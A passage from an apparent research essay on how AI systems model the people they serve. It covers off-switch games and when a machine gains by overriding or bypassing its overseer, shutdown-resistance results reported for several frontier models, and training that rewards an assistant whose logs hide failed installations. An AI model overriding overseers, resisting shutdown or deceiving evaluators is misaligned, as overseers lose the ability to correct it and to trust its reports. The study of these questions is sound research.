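| Favours options that might plausibly be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot made the wrong assumption, its help was worse than no help for four of the five learners. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. The robots trained with other kinds of learner all made things worse for the learner in the first row. The small loss in the last row under the right model comes from imperfect training, since the robot could have matched that learner by following every suggestion.

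A person who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss plays poorly alone, but Chan and colleagues found that this person was the easiest to help. Each suggestion reveals whether the last round was a win, so the robot can keep track of payoffs it cannot see. With the robot's help, this person did almost as well as the best unassisted learner. More generally, human-robot teams did best when the person's early suggestions carried the most information about which option was best. In a variant where the robot could act before the person, robots learned to try various options first to give the person experience, then watch what the person chose, and finally play the option that seemed best.

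Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, extended the idea to tasks with several steps, where people also have to learn what their actions do. Simulated people moved around a small grid, and the system tried to infer which of 25 possible rewards they had. When it wrongly treated a learner as someone whose behaviour never changes, even 181 demonstrations barely raised the probability it gave to the true reward above the 4% expected from a blind guess.

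The system's inferences were worst for the earliest demonstrations. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them. The system usually did much better if it correctly assumed that the person was learning, even if it was wrong about some details of how they learned.

They also found that a learner can reveal more about their preferences than an expert. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows that the buttons make no difference, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer. A learner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples.

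### When a known bias helps

Other departures from rational behaviour can also be informative, if the system's model of the person includes them. In the patch example, a rational reviewer always picks the thorough fix, whether it is worth 3, 5 or 7, so an assistant can infer only that the fix is worth more than 1. The short-sighted reviewer picks the quick patch 88% of the time if the fix is worth 3, 50% if it is worth 5 and 12% if it is worth 7. An assistant whose model includes the 0.2 factor can therefore infer the fix's value from how often the reviewer picks the quick patch.

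*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested whether a system can learn more about what people want from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. It used eight simulated biases, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. The biases were simulated because nobody knows the true rewards of real people, so inferences about them can't be checked. In small random environments, a system with the right model learned more from the biased person at some setting of every bias except one, which affected how people perceive gains and losses.

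In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge between two others, and the system had to infer which of four rewards the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the system learned almost nothing from them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged normally if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. This difference gave the system about half the information it needed to identify the reward.

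In the same study, when the system treated biased people's errors as random, its conclusions were often so bad that it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its initial guess. In one example, a person walked to a small reward nearby because they did not look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The system concluded that the two rewards were about equally good, the same mistake the assistant made about the patches.

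Chan and colleagues found that in many cases a system could avoid most of this damage by identifying the type of bias, even if it misjudged the bias's strength. Modelling a short-sighted person as short-sighted also helped, even when the formula for short-sightedness was wrong. These results fit the patch example, where any assumed weight below 0.6 leads the assistant to the right choice. They are also compatible with Skalse and Abate's findings, because a slight error can be disastrous for rare rewards without much effect on average results in small simulated environments.

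Chan and colleagues say that an AI system needs a precise model of a person's bias to learn more from that person than from a rational one. Each of their simulated people had one bias with a known formula, but real people have several biases at once, including some that researchers have not yet described.

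## Overriding a person the system judges mistaken

A system that infers what people want can also conclude that a person's instruction conflicts with those wants. Suppose the coding assistant estimates that a patch will fix the shop's invoices, but the reviewer rejects it. Either the patch is bad or the reviewer has made a mistake, and the assistant's response depends on how often it thinks reviewers are wrong. If the assistant overestimates this, it will override people who were right.

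### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one machine, one person and one proposed action. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The paper examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason.

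The action is worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine tries to maximise value for the person, and it moves first. It can:

- act without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either allows it (U) or switches the machine off (0).

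Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −8. Acting without asking yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. A rational person allows the action only if it is good, so deferring yields an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring to a rational person is best whatever the machine's distribution. The person's decision turns U into max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average cannot be lower than the average from acting or from stopping:

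E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad values of U. Even a machine that is 99% sure its plan is good gains by asking, because asking carries no penalty in this game and the person blocks the plan in the 1% of cases where it is bad.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring yields

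0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

This exceeds 2.8 only while e is below about 0.35. Above that rate, not asking has the higher expected value. At e = 0.4, by Bayes' rule, good and bad values would be equally likely after a rejection. The action would still be worth 1 on average, so the machine would go ahead despite the rejection.

If a machine estimates the person's error rate e at 0.4, it calculates an expected payoff of only 2.32 from deferring, so it acts and gets 2.8. If the true rate is 0.1, deferring would have yielded 5.08, so acting loses 2.28. The opposite mistake loses less in this example, because a machine that estimates 0.1 when the true rate is 0.4 defers and loses 0.48. If the situation repeats, a machine that never asks the person also gets no answers that could correct its estimate.

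*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief about U and allows different error rates for good and bad actions. If the person rejects good actions at rate r and approves bad ones at rate q, deferring in our example yields 6(1 − r) − 3.2q. A careless reviewer who approves everything (r = 0, q = 1) gives the machine 2.8, the same as acting alone, so it would gain nothing by bypassing them. An overcautious reviewer who catches every bad patch but also rejects 60% of the good ones gives it 2.4, so it would gain by bypassing them.

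Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also analyse a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

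σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, U, so it measures how well their decisions track that value. C is the chance that they overrule the machine's best guess. The subtracted term is the machine's expected loss if people overruled it at random. If the machine is certain, σ² is zero and only the loss remains. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds, in a different model, that a machine with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to an error-prone person.

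Designers could make the machine less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gives the machine a stronger incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that its usefulness drops more steeply when it has more actions to choose from.

An AI system that is confident about what a person wants will stop asking them if it has even slight doubts about their reliability. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant that thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If the user answers wrongly more than about 1.2% of the time, booking outright is better. At a 2% error rate, the assistant would book even after hearing "no". It would then put only about a 16% chance on the user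 wanting the hotel, but a wanted hotel is worth 45 on average and an unwanted one −5. Neth argues that a machine can value information from people without deferring to them, because it can listen to the answer and then ignore it.

### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person and decides whether to follow each one. The robot uses the orders to infer what the person wants. If the person is perfectly rational, the best robot always obeys. If the person sometimes errs, a robot with the right model can do better than it would by following every order literally, because it can combine evidence from many orders. For example, an assistant that has seen a reviewer choose readable code fifty times has some reason to question a single late-night order for less readable code. The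 less reliable the person is, the more the robot eventually gains, although it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence.

These gains depend on the robot's model of the person. Milli and colleagues found that a wrong estimate of the person's reliability does no harm if the robot picks the preferences that make the orders most probable, because the error only rescales the inferred values. The error does affect a robot that weighs the orders against prior beliefs, so this robot is more fragile, even though it is optimal when its model is perfect.

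Leaving out something the person cares about is more serious than including something irrelevant. Suppose a reviewer can choose patches of 100, 200 or 300 lines and orders the 200-line one because it is the easiest to understand. An assistant that assumes each line has a fixed value can explain a preference for the shortest or longest patch, but no fixed value makes the middle one the sole best choice, so the assistant will treat the order as a mistake. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that were missing some of them obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards models with too many features.

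Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period. The robot obeys, for example, the first ten orders and checks whether each was the best action under the preferences it would infer from that order alone. If the robot's model has the right features, the orders should nearly always pass this check. If too many fail, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without a trial period when features were missing, and no worse when they weren't. Milli and colleagues still want robots to eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but think that for now they should lean towards obedience.

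### Errors that no instruction can correct

In the examples so far, the machine overrides people because it thinks they are wrong too often. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a machine with a high opinion of its overseer can ignore a shutdown order too. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine pursues a person's goals while learning what they are.)

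In Carey's example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One machine in ten has a programming error that flips a sign, so it calculates the two possible values as 2 and 54. The faulty machine assumes that the person gives the right order more than 99% of the time, and it is still uncertain which value is correct. But both values are better than the safe alternative or shutting down, so nothing the person does can change its choice. In 5% of cases the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative and people would be better off without the machine.

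Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. In our first example, a machine whose prior left out the −8 would be certain that the action was worth 10, and would attribute every rejection to human error.

Hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown order helps because the person can order the safe alternative and then shut down any machine that does something else, which yields an average of 0.9. This protection disappears if the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the order works. Carey considers rewarding the machine for shutting down, but a large reward makes sound machines shut down as well. A reward equal to what the machine would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the shutdown button leaves it worse off, but fails if doing so brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts.

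The trial period would also miss some faults. Carey imagines a system that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. During the trial it predicts every order correctly, because both actions look the same to it. If the good action is shutting down, the system passes the trial and then ignores shutdown orders permanently.

Even a well-designed system may be unable to tell what a correction means. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is best under two different goals, seeing a perfectly rational person take it cannot make the system certain which goal is right. For example, a reviewer may reject a patch because they want shorter code or because they want safer code. If rejection is the right response in both cases, the assistant cannot learn from it which to aim for next time.

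### When the person and the machine see different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a machine can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

In their example, an assistant has a piece of code that will delete some files. The code suits either version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. The assistant knows which version the code suits, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. The four combinations of code version and computer version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

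| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 (does nothing) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "shall I run it?", users with version 1.0 should refuse and users with version 2.0 should agree, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The assistant bypasses the user partly so that a user who is asked knows the question concerns the newer code.

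This result depends largely on how little the assistant can communicate. If it could also tell the user which code it had, asking every time would yield 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the machine can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if the person already knows everything it knows.

Between these extremes, giving overseers better information can lead an assistant to consult them less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant asks users about both kinds of code when they know only the first digit. When users know the full version number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant runs one kind of code without asking. The extra knowledge allows a better division of labour, which requires the assistant to act alone more often. Letting the assistant tell the person slightly more can have the same effect.

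Overseers also have limited time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats when to involve a person as a separate problem, in which the machine does not have to infer what the person wants.

### Should deference depend on beliefs about the person?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want a machine's deference to follow from its beliefs. Such a machine can defer more to an engineer than to a toddler. It also has an incentive to keep its off switch working, which a machine that follows a rule to obey the switch may lack.

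*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) defends a version of this view. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if it keeps running will try to prevent its own shutdown. Thorstad objects that this ignores what the agent learns from a request to stop, which is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous and should change what the agent prefers. Our first example supports this if the machine's model of the person is roughly right. With an error rate of 0.1, a rejection cuts the chance that the action is good from 60% to 14%, and stopping becomes clearly best. With an assumed rate of 0.4, the same rejection does not change the decision. Thorstad replies to such worries that anyone who expects a catastrophe must argue that advanced agents will be badly confused about people's preferences or indifferent to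 them, even after an emphatic warning.

Carey answers that people need a shutdown button precisely when the machine's other parts have failed, so the button should not depend on those parts. Neth adds that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. Once people can err, designers need the right prior over those preferences, which is presumably just as hard to specify. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the game also assumes the machine already tries to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that engineers have to build in the premise that interventions are informative, since behaviour alone cannot establish it.

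Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* also objects that uncertainty is only a temporary reason to defer. In our example, deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time yields 5.08. A machine that could disable its switch, watch the person until it knew the value of the action, and then decide for itself would expect 6. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it may resist shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves this possibility out, because the machine's only source of information is the person's decision.

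This would be harmless if the machine always ended up with the right values, and according to Arbital, a method for ensuring that would solve the larger problem. But the machine could learn everything it can and still be wrong, as happened to the assistant that misread a short-sighted reviewer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, not about making paperclips, which is what people most need to correct.

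Several researchers have therefore tried to make shutdown independent of the machine's beliefs about people. Carey suggests a small module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks obedience to the off switch above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Thornley proposes agents with no preference between longer and shorter runs, which would have no reason to prolong their operation.

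Thorstad argues that Thornley's approach sacrifices too much performance. In a simple coin-collecting game, an agent can press a button to postpone the end from the second step to the fifth. An agent trained to be neutral about the game's length presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad finds the evidence thin. In the most comprehensive test Thorstad discusses, by Schlatter and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their task between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, the resistance disappeared when the instructions either explained how to comply or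 gave the reason for the shutdown.

These results fit Thorstad's view that what a system understands about a request affects whether it complies. They are also a reason not to rely on that understanding alone, since an overseer in an emergency may have no time to explain. The case for making a system comply whatever it believes seems strongest for the stop command, where wrongly refusing can do great harm and wrongly obeying usually does little. It is weaker for ordinary instructions, where an assistant that never questioned an obvious mistake would be much less useful.

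A stop command that always works still depends on someone using it in time. Nayebi's proof that the design benefits people as well as obeying them assumes a modest level of human vigilance. The designers' safety case, rather than the system, then contains the model of the overseer, just as Boeing's safety case contained an assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

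## What language models represent about people, and how accurately

A language model learns to model people without anyone designing it to, because it is trained to predict text that people wrote. Suppose half the code review comments in its training data come from beginners and half from experienced programmers. When a patch looks tidy, beginners write "looks good" 80% of the time and experienced programmers 20%. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart can do no better than give "looks good" a probability of 50%, and its average penalty, measured by the logarithmic loss used in training, is 0.69. A model that infers the writer's group from earlier comments can reduce the penalty to 0.50. Training therefore favours any internal pattern that separates the two groups, even though nobody labelled the writers.

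A language model can also predict text better if it tracks what the writer believes and wants. For example, a reviewer who wrongly thinks an invoicing bug is fixed will write that the ticket can be closed, so predicting that comment is easier if the model tracks what the reviewer believes as well as what the code does. This explains why a language model might represent people, but it does not show that a particular model represents the person it is talking to, or that it does so accurately.

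### Reading the user from a model's activations

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked for a user model inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. Each layer of LLaMa2Chat-13B produces 5,120 numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment it processes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights fitted to predict something, such as whether the user is over 64.

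Chen and colleagues could not find real conversations labelled with users' characteristics, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations with role-played users, each assigned an age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. The researchers ended each conversation with the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and fitted probes to the activations at its last word. On held-out conversations, these reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

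They then tested whether changing the activations changes the answers. They fitted a second set of probes, called control probes, at the end of the user's message, and added each probe's direction to the activations in ten layers while the model answered. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards a different group each time. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the groups correctly for at least 93% of the questions on every attribute, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

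Some of the effects would be hard to notice from a single answer. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

In the last part of the study, 19 people used a chat window with a dashboard that showed the probes' readings and let users change them. After six turns of conversation, the readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the figures for role-played users. Over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. When another set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the ten-day trip he had asked for to eight days. The results suggest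 that the readings may be less accurate for women, but there were too few participants, nearly all of them highly educated, to measure the gap reliably.

### A user model, or only the user's words?

A probe can score well because the wording of the text reveals the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reanalysed the role-played conversations with a classifier that used only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, without a language model. The table compares its accuracy with the published results.

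| Attribute | Reading probe | Wording alone | Questions on which steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 97% |

The classifier, which used only the wording of the conversations, did about as well as the probes. When Garg fitted it to conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by LLaMa2Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the cues came from the writing style of the model playing the user. The probes' accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, and Chen and colleagues had argued from this that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But deeper layers might just make the same cues easier to extract with a weighted sum. Garg concludes only that, because the conversations were written to display each attribute, high accuracy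 on them shows neither that the model has a user model nor that it lacks one.

The steering results are better evidence, because steering along a direction that only tracked word counts would not change a chatbot's answers. They show that steering along these directions changes the answers, but not that the model uses the directions in ordinary conversation. GPT-4 judged the answers, so "success" means that they matched what another language model associates with each group.

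The user study offers a little evidence about ordinary conversation. Chen and colleagues noticed several times that the dashboard was wrong about a user but still matched how the chatbot was treating them. For example, the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to a man who had said nothing about his gender, and the dashboard listed him as a woman. We would expect this if the probe measures something that affects the model's responses.

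Later work suggests that reading and changing a representation are separate problems. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The directions that read these concepts best had almost no effect on behaviour. In Gemma, a direction that separated true from false statements little better than chance still changed the model's answers. The mismatch was milder in the earlier dashboard study, where the reading probes were slightly more accurate than the control probes but steered less reliably. How accurately a dashboard describes the user may therefore be a poor guide to how well its controls work.

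Newer models also represent attributes of their users. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B for 13 such attributes. It compressed each model's internal state into a "user vector". Probes could recover the attributes from this vector almost as well as from the full state.

### Expecting people to be too rational

Predicting what a user will choose is much harder than inferring the user's age. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 to predict a participant's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems from a dataset in which at least 15 people had answered each one.

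When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule and 0.61 with people's actual choices. The correlation between people's choices and the rule was only 0.48. The more capable of the five models generally predicted that people would be more rational. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave less rational answers that were closer to what the humans had done.

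Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier and sometimes treated every outcome as equally likely. Reasoning raised GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with human choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also raised the average squared error from 0.14 to 0.16. The error probably rose because reasoning produced the same answer every time, which amounts to predicting that everyone will make the same choice. A model can therefore get better at predicting which option is most popular while estimating its share of choices less accurately. For example, if 65% of people choose option A, predicting that everyone will choose it gives a squared error of 0.12, while predicting an even split gives 0.02.

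Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem of inferring preferences from choices, which is the one that matters for reward inference. They gave the models 47 decisions in which someone picked a set of candies, and had them compare the decisions in pairs by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular candy. For example, taking that candy when two others were available instead is stronger evidence than taking it when there was no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with a calculation that inverts the Boltzmann formula. When electric shocks replaced the candies, its correlation with people's ranking was 0.87.

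People also interpret one another's choices as nearly rational, although they aren't. The models have therefore learned how people explain one another's choices, not how people actually choose. An assistant that infers preferences this way would wrongly conclude that the short-sighted reviewer, who picks quick patches but values thorough fixes more, prefers quick patches. A person checking this inference might well find it convincing, because they would have made the same one.

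Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may be partly responsible, since editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from books and articles before publication. They did not test this. They also had no data on how people predict other people's gambles, so they could not tell whether the models are worse at this than people are.

It is uncertain whether current models still make this error. The later studies of risky choice cited here tested what models choose for themselves, and a model could choose rationally yet correctly predict that people won't. The studies' results also differ. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that two of the models it tested followed expected value far more consistently than people do, while the others varied about as people did. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), most models' attitudes to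 risk resembled those of human subjects.

### Centaur

If ordinary text gives a distorted picture of how people choose, an obvious remedy is to train a model on the choices themselves. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, into plain language and called the collection Psych-101. To create their model, Centaur, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses, keeping the original weights fixed and training only a set of added weights equal to 0.15% of the total.

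The first test used the 10% of participants who had been kept out of training. Centaur's average penalty per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had built for the specific experiments. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did, while the cognitive models gave about 57%. Centaur predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

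The harder tests changed the experiment:

- **A new story.** Psych-101 contains a task about spaceships looking for treasure. In a version about magic carpets, which Centaur had not seen, its penalty was 0.51, against 0.61 for the cognitive model.
- **A new structure.** In a game with three options to learn about, where training had included games with two options and with more than three, Centaur scored 0.42 and the cognitive model 0.98. Guessing would score 1.10.
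- **A new domain.** On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of training, Centaur improved on Llama from 1.92 to 1.65. There was no cognitive model to compare it with.

In these tests, Centaur predicted a person's next choice from what that person had done so far. Binz and colleagues also used it to simulate whole games, with each choice based on its own earlier ones. In one game, some people plan ahead while others just repeat choices that were rewarded. Centaur's runs showed the same split, which a model of the average participant would not have reproduced.

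### What Centaur's critics found

People's past choices can be very informative even to a predictor that knows nothing about the task. If people in a two-option game repeat their last choice 80% of the time, a predictor that always gives repetition an 80% chance has an average log loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for one that gives both options even odds. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur beat the cognitive models even when it was given no psychological task, and did worse than those models on some tasks when the choice history was removed.

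Researchers at Zhejiang University ran similar tests in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They tested it with the instructions deleted, with everything except the choices deleted, and with the instructions replaced by an order to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when it saw only the choices. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions.

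The "J" test seems to me the least convincing of these, or rather it would if Centaur's job were to obey.

Centaur is meant to predict what people did, and the transcript still showed them choosing other letters, so a good predictor should discount the instruction to choose a particular one. The choices-only result is harder to dismiss, and it shows that a low penalty on these tasks doesn't prove that a model has understood the task. But Centaur did significantly better with the original instructions in every comparison, so it was using them as well as patterns in people's choices.

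Two other critiques concern what Centaur explains. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that the model lacks the basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and could fit data from sources other than people. Binz and colleagues have some evidence against the last point. In a study where participants predicted either human or artificial players, Centaur was right about the humans 64% of the time and about the artificial players 35% of the time. Live Science sent Binz and colleagues questions about the newer findings for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication.

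When an AI system models its overseer, the dispute over whether it relies on shortcuts matters more than the dispute over whether its modeling involves real cognition. A system that predicts approval because a reviewer usually approves will be wrong about a patch that the reviewer would immediately reject.

The training that turns a language model into an assistant may make it a worse model of people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) states this finding in its title and introduces a successor to Psych-101 that covers 208,021 participants.

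### Simulated people who are too much alike

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, for instance by age, gender and politics, and have the model answer as that person. Companies can test products on simulated users in the same way. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human annotators to check their role-played conversations.

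These simulations get some averages roughly right. According to the review of earlier work in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), they can match average human answers and have predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. In a preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between the simulated and real rankings of 22 questions by their average answer. But the averages for individual questions could be far off. For example, simulated respondents on average reported walking a few times a week, while real respondents reported walking a few times a month.

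The more consistent failure is that simulated people agree with one another too much. In the same test, their answers varied less than real people's. After training on an earlier wave of the survey, the model could predict which questions divide people most, but it still underestimated how much people disagree on them.

If simulated reviewers all respond like the typical reviewer, they can ruin a test of an AI system even when the average is nearly right. Suppose a patch has a bug that only one reviewer in ten would find, because those reviewers have customers abroad and always check the dates on invoices. The simulated reviewers would give the patch 100% approval instead of 90%. The average is off by only ten points, but none of the simulated reviewers finds the bug.

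Adding demographic details produces a different distortion, which exaggerates the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real respondents' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation among simulated respondents. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. The study calls the simulated population a caricature and rejects the common worry that language models erase group differences.

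The two findings are compatible because a simulation can exaggerate the differences between political groups while removing most of the disagreement within them. Suppose real answers have a variance of 100, of which 10 comes from differences between political groups and 90 from differences among people who share the same politics. A simulation with a variance of 20 between groups and 10 within them has a total variance of only 30, so its people are too alike overall. But politics explains two-thirds of that variation, compared with a tenth of the variation in the real answers.

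Language models also represent some groups of people less accurately than others. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites research on multinational surveys which found that simulated answers lean towards those of Western, English-speaking and urban populations. One reason may be who writes the training text. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) points out that this text comes from people who write in public, and contains only what they choose to say there.

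Language models that simulate survey respondents also don't reliably reproduce the links between people's traits and their answers. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) describes earlier research in which these links often differed from those in the real survey, and sometimes ran in the opposite direction. A simulation could therefore match the overall average while being wrong about which people hold which view.

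Information about an individual helps a language model simulate that person more than a demographic label does. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated people varied more when the model had each person's other survey answers. They also reproduced some complex interactions between traits that simulations based on demographics missed. But this method requires real answers from each person, and with enough of them a language model may not be necessary. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė in which a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method for generating correlated answers, did as well as the best simulated respondents.

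## Training against evaluators who see only part of the result

Language models learn about people in general from text, but they learn what their evaluators approve of from the evaluators' ratings, which depend on what the evaluators believe the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared on video to be holding it, so the evaluators rewarded that too.

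An overseer works under partial observability when they see only part of what a system did or caused. This becomes more common as AI systems do more of their work out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users, who can rate an answer without having seen the web pages it is based on.

### How training can favour the worse assistant

Suppose two versions of a coding assistant install a shop's invoicing software on new servers. Version A succeeds 70% of the time, and its log always shows whether the installation worked. Version B succeeds 50% of the time, but its log looks clean whether or not the installation worked. Evaluators see only the logs, and they believe that 90% of installations with clean logs succeeded.

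| Version | How often it succeeds | How often evaluators credit it with success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 90% |

Training on these ratings favours version B. The average rating rises by 20 percentage points while the real success rate falls by 20. More ratings don't help, and neither do more evaluators if they all read the same logs.

The evaluators' nine-in-ten rule may have been accurate for earlier assistants, whose logs were usually clean because the installation had worked. Training then changes why logs are clean, which makes the rule inaccurate. Version B keeps its advantage until evaluators' confidence that a clean log means a working installation drops below 70%. Lang and colleagues note that even evaluators who saw none of the results would give ratings that were right on average if they knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge.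 But people with that much knowledge of a system would have little need to evaluate it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues turn this into a general account by adding beliefs to the Boltzmann-rational formula. Let s be everything that happened in one run of the system, G(s) its real value to the evaluator, and o what the evaluator saw. The evaluator's belief function, B(s | o), is the probability they assign to s after seeing o. They value what they saw at

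G_obs(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s)

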